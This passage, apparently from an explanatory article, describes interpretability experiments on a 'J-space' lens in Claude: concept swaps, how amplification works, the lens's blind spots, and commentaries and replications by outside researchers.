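| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
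| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through (a French sentence had been added) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, answers that required naming or reasoning about the language almost always followed the swap, but the swap had little effect on continuing the passage or spotting the change of language. *J-Space*, an article published on Hugging Face, describes this as two routes for using the same fact, with the swap disrupting only one.

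"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings at similar rates in all these tasks, whether or not changing it altered the answer. A display of active concepts would therefore not have shown which answers depended on it.

The experiment doesn't show that the model can continue the text without any representation of its language. The swap didn't change the passage, so attention heads could still get the language from its Spanish words.

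A related experiment tested line length, which a model has to track to know where to start a new line. When the model was just continuing text, no numbers appeared in its J-space, yet it broke the lines in about the right places. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered 46. Replacing the forties with sixties changed the answer to 65 but didn't move the line breaks. The swap had little to replace during continuation, since no numbers appeared in the J-space then. The stronger evidence is that the model used the length without representing it there.

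The same concept can also have different roles at different depths. The researchers described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then asked the model to name either the country or a different one. Removing "France" from the first third of the J-space's active layers barely affected the model's answer when it was asked to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was asked for a different one. Removing "France" from the last third made the model less likely to say it under either instruction.

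### How a small component can have a large effect

Later layers respond unusually strongly to J-space directions. In the middle of the network, the next MLP layer amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random vectors of the same length. Suppose the J-space component accounts for 7% of the variance in a vector of length 1, so that its length is 0.26 and the remainder's is 0.96. If the next layer amplified the J-space component tenfold and left the remainder unchanged, their lengths would become 2.6 and 0.96. The real response also depends on what else is in the residual stream, but a component's size before a layer can be a poor guide to its size afterward.

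Important features can have high individual activations even though they account for a small share of total activity. Gurnee and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features aligned with the J-space were active less often than average but more strongly.

The strength of a single concept can also be informative. In one experiment, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in prompts that asked different things about it. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, changed the answers for capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was made at double strength. At normal strength, the swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and none of 48 for numbers. They worked best where the original concept's J-lens vector was strongly present. Activity is thus a better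 guide for comparing the strength of concepts within the J-space than for comparing the J-space with everything outside it.

Most of the computation still happens outside the J-space. In an attribution graph for the sum above, with J-lens vectors as nodes, most of the influence on the answer ran through unnamed remainder nodes. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to have done the first addition outside the J-space and put only the result, 21, into it.

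### What the lens can miss

The J-lens can name only concepts that are single tokens. For "photosynthesis", it shows the fragment "phot". Some swaps may therefore have failed because the lens had the wrong direction for a concept the model was using. This is one possible reason for the failures with numbers. The researchers also tested a different method that gives whole words their own vectors. When they used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, the model's answer to a question about the composer's nationality changed from Russian to German. Swapping the vectors for the first fragments of the names did not produce this change.

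In roughly the first third of the network, the readings are mostly noise. Either the model has nothing there it could put into words, or the lens fails to read what is there. An experiment that didn't use the lens suggests that the model's activity does change at about this depth. The researchers fed the model blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through, the activity was usually close to that for one country or the other.

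The limit on how many J-lens vectors count as "a few" is also a choice. Gurnee and colleagues call it somewhat arbitrary, and they used 10, 16 or 25 in different experiments. They based 25 on the point where adding another J-lens vector improved the description no more than adding a random vector would. A higher limit would give the J-space a larger share of the variance, so the figure of "less than a tenth" depends partly on this choice. In a forum comment, Viswanath reported that the model's ability to report concepts rose smoothly as the limit increased, with no sharp boundary.

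### Commentary and replications

*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) is a commentary that Anthropic invited from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. They consider the parallels striking, but point out that the J-space is a set of overlapping directions in ordinary units, whereas their theory predicts specialised neurons in the brain. They also consider 25 concepts high compared with the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory, and suspect that several tokens often describe one idea. Later tests supported this. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at once, and only one or two at any single layer.

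Dehaene and Naccache also proposed testing whether the model needs the J-space to connect items separated by a delay. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested using sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent.

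A critical essay, *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, objects that the whole analysis depends on what the model can report. The lens does select directions for their effect on output, so changing them would be expected to affect output more than changing the remainder does. But this alone doesn't explain why replacing 21 with 63 produces 133, or why a swap that changes which language the model names leaves it writing in Spanish.

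Researchers outside Anthropic have begun to test the method on open models. *JLence* rebuilt the lens for Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and checked its calculations numerically. Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. On some prompts, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the evidence that the concept comes first may be weaker in that model. Nanda thinks the lens has found something significant but warns against reading too much into explanations made after seeing the results.

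*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) raises the more general problem that a message can affect an answer without the receiving part doing any reasoning. In its example, one part of a network tracks who holds each object, and another tracks where each person is. In the first story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers ask where the football is in the first story, but replace the message from the part that tracks objects with the one it sent in the second story.

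The output is "room" if the receiving part does not use the message, and "kitchen" if the message already contains the finished answer. It is "hospital" only if the receiving part takes "Bill" from the message and looks up Bill's place in its own memory. Small language models that He and Wu built for this purpose gave the third kind of answer in 97% of cases. Another model, trained on different data, passed on the finished answer instead, although accuracy, ablation and ordinary patching gave the same results for both kinds of model.

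By this standard, the swaps in the sum are good evidence, because a model that merely passed on the inserted number would have answered 63 both times. The removal experiments are harder to interpret. When He and Wu gave a network a second route between its parts, ablation made the workspace look almost unnecessary, yet swapping messages showed that the network was still using the workspace. Claude's success at multiple-choice questions after its J-space was removed therefore doesn't prove that it normally answers them without using the J-space.
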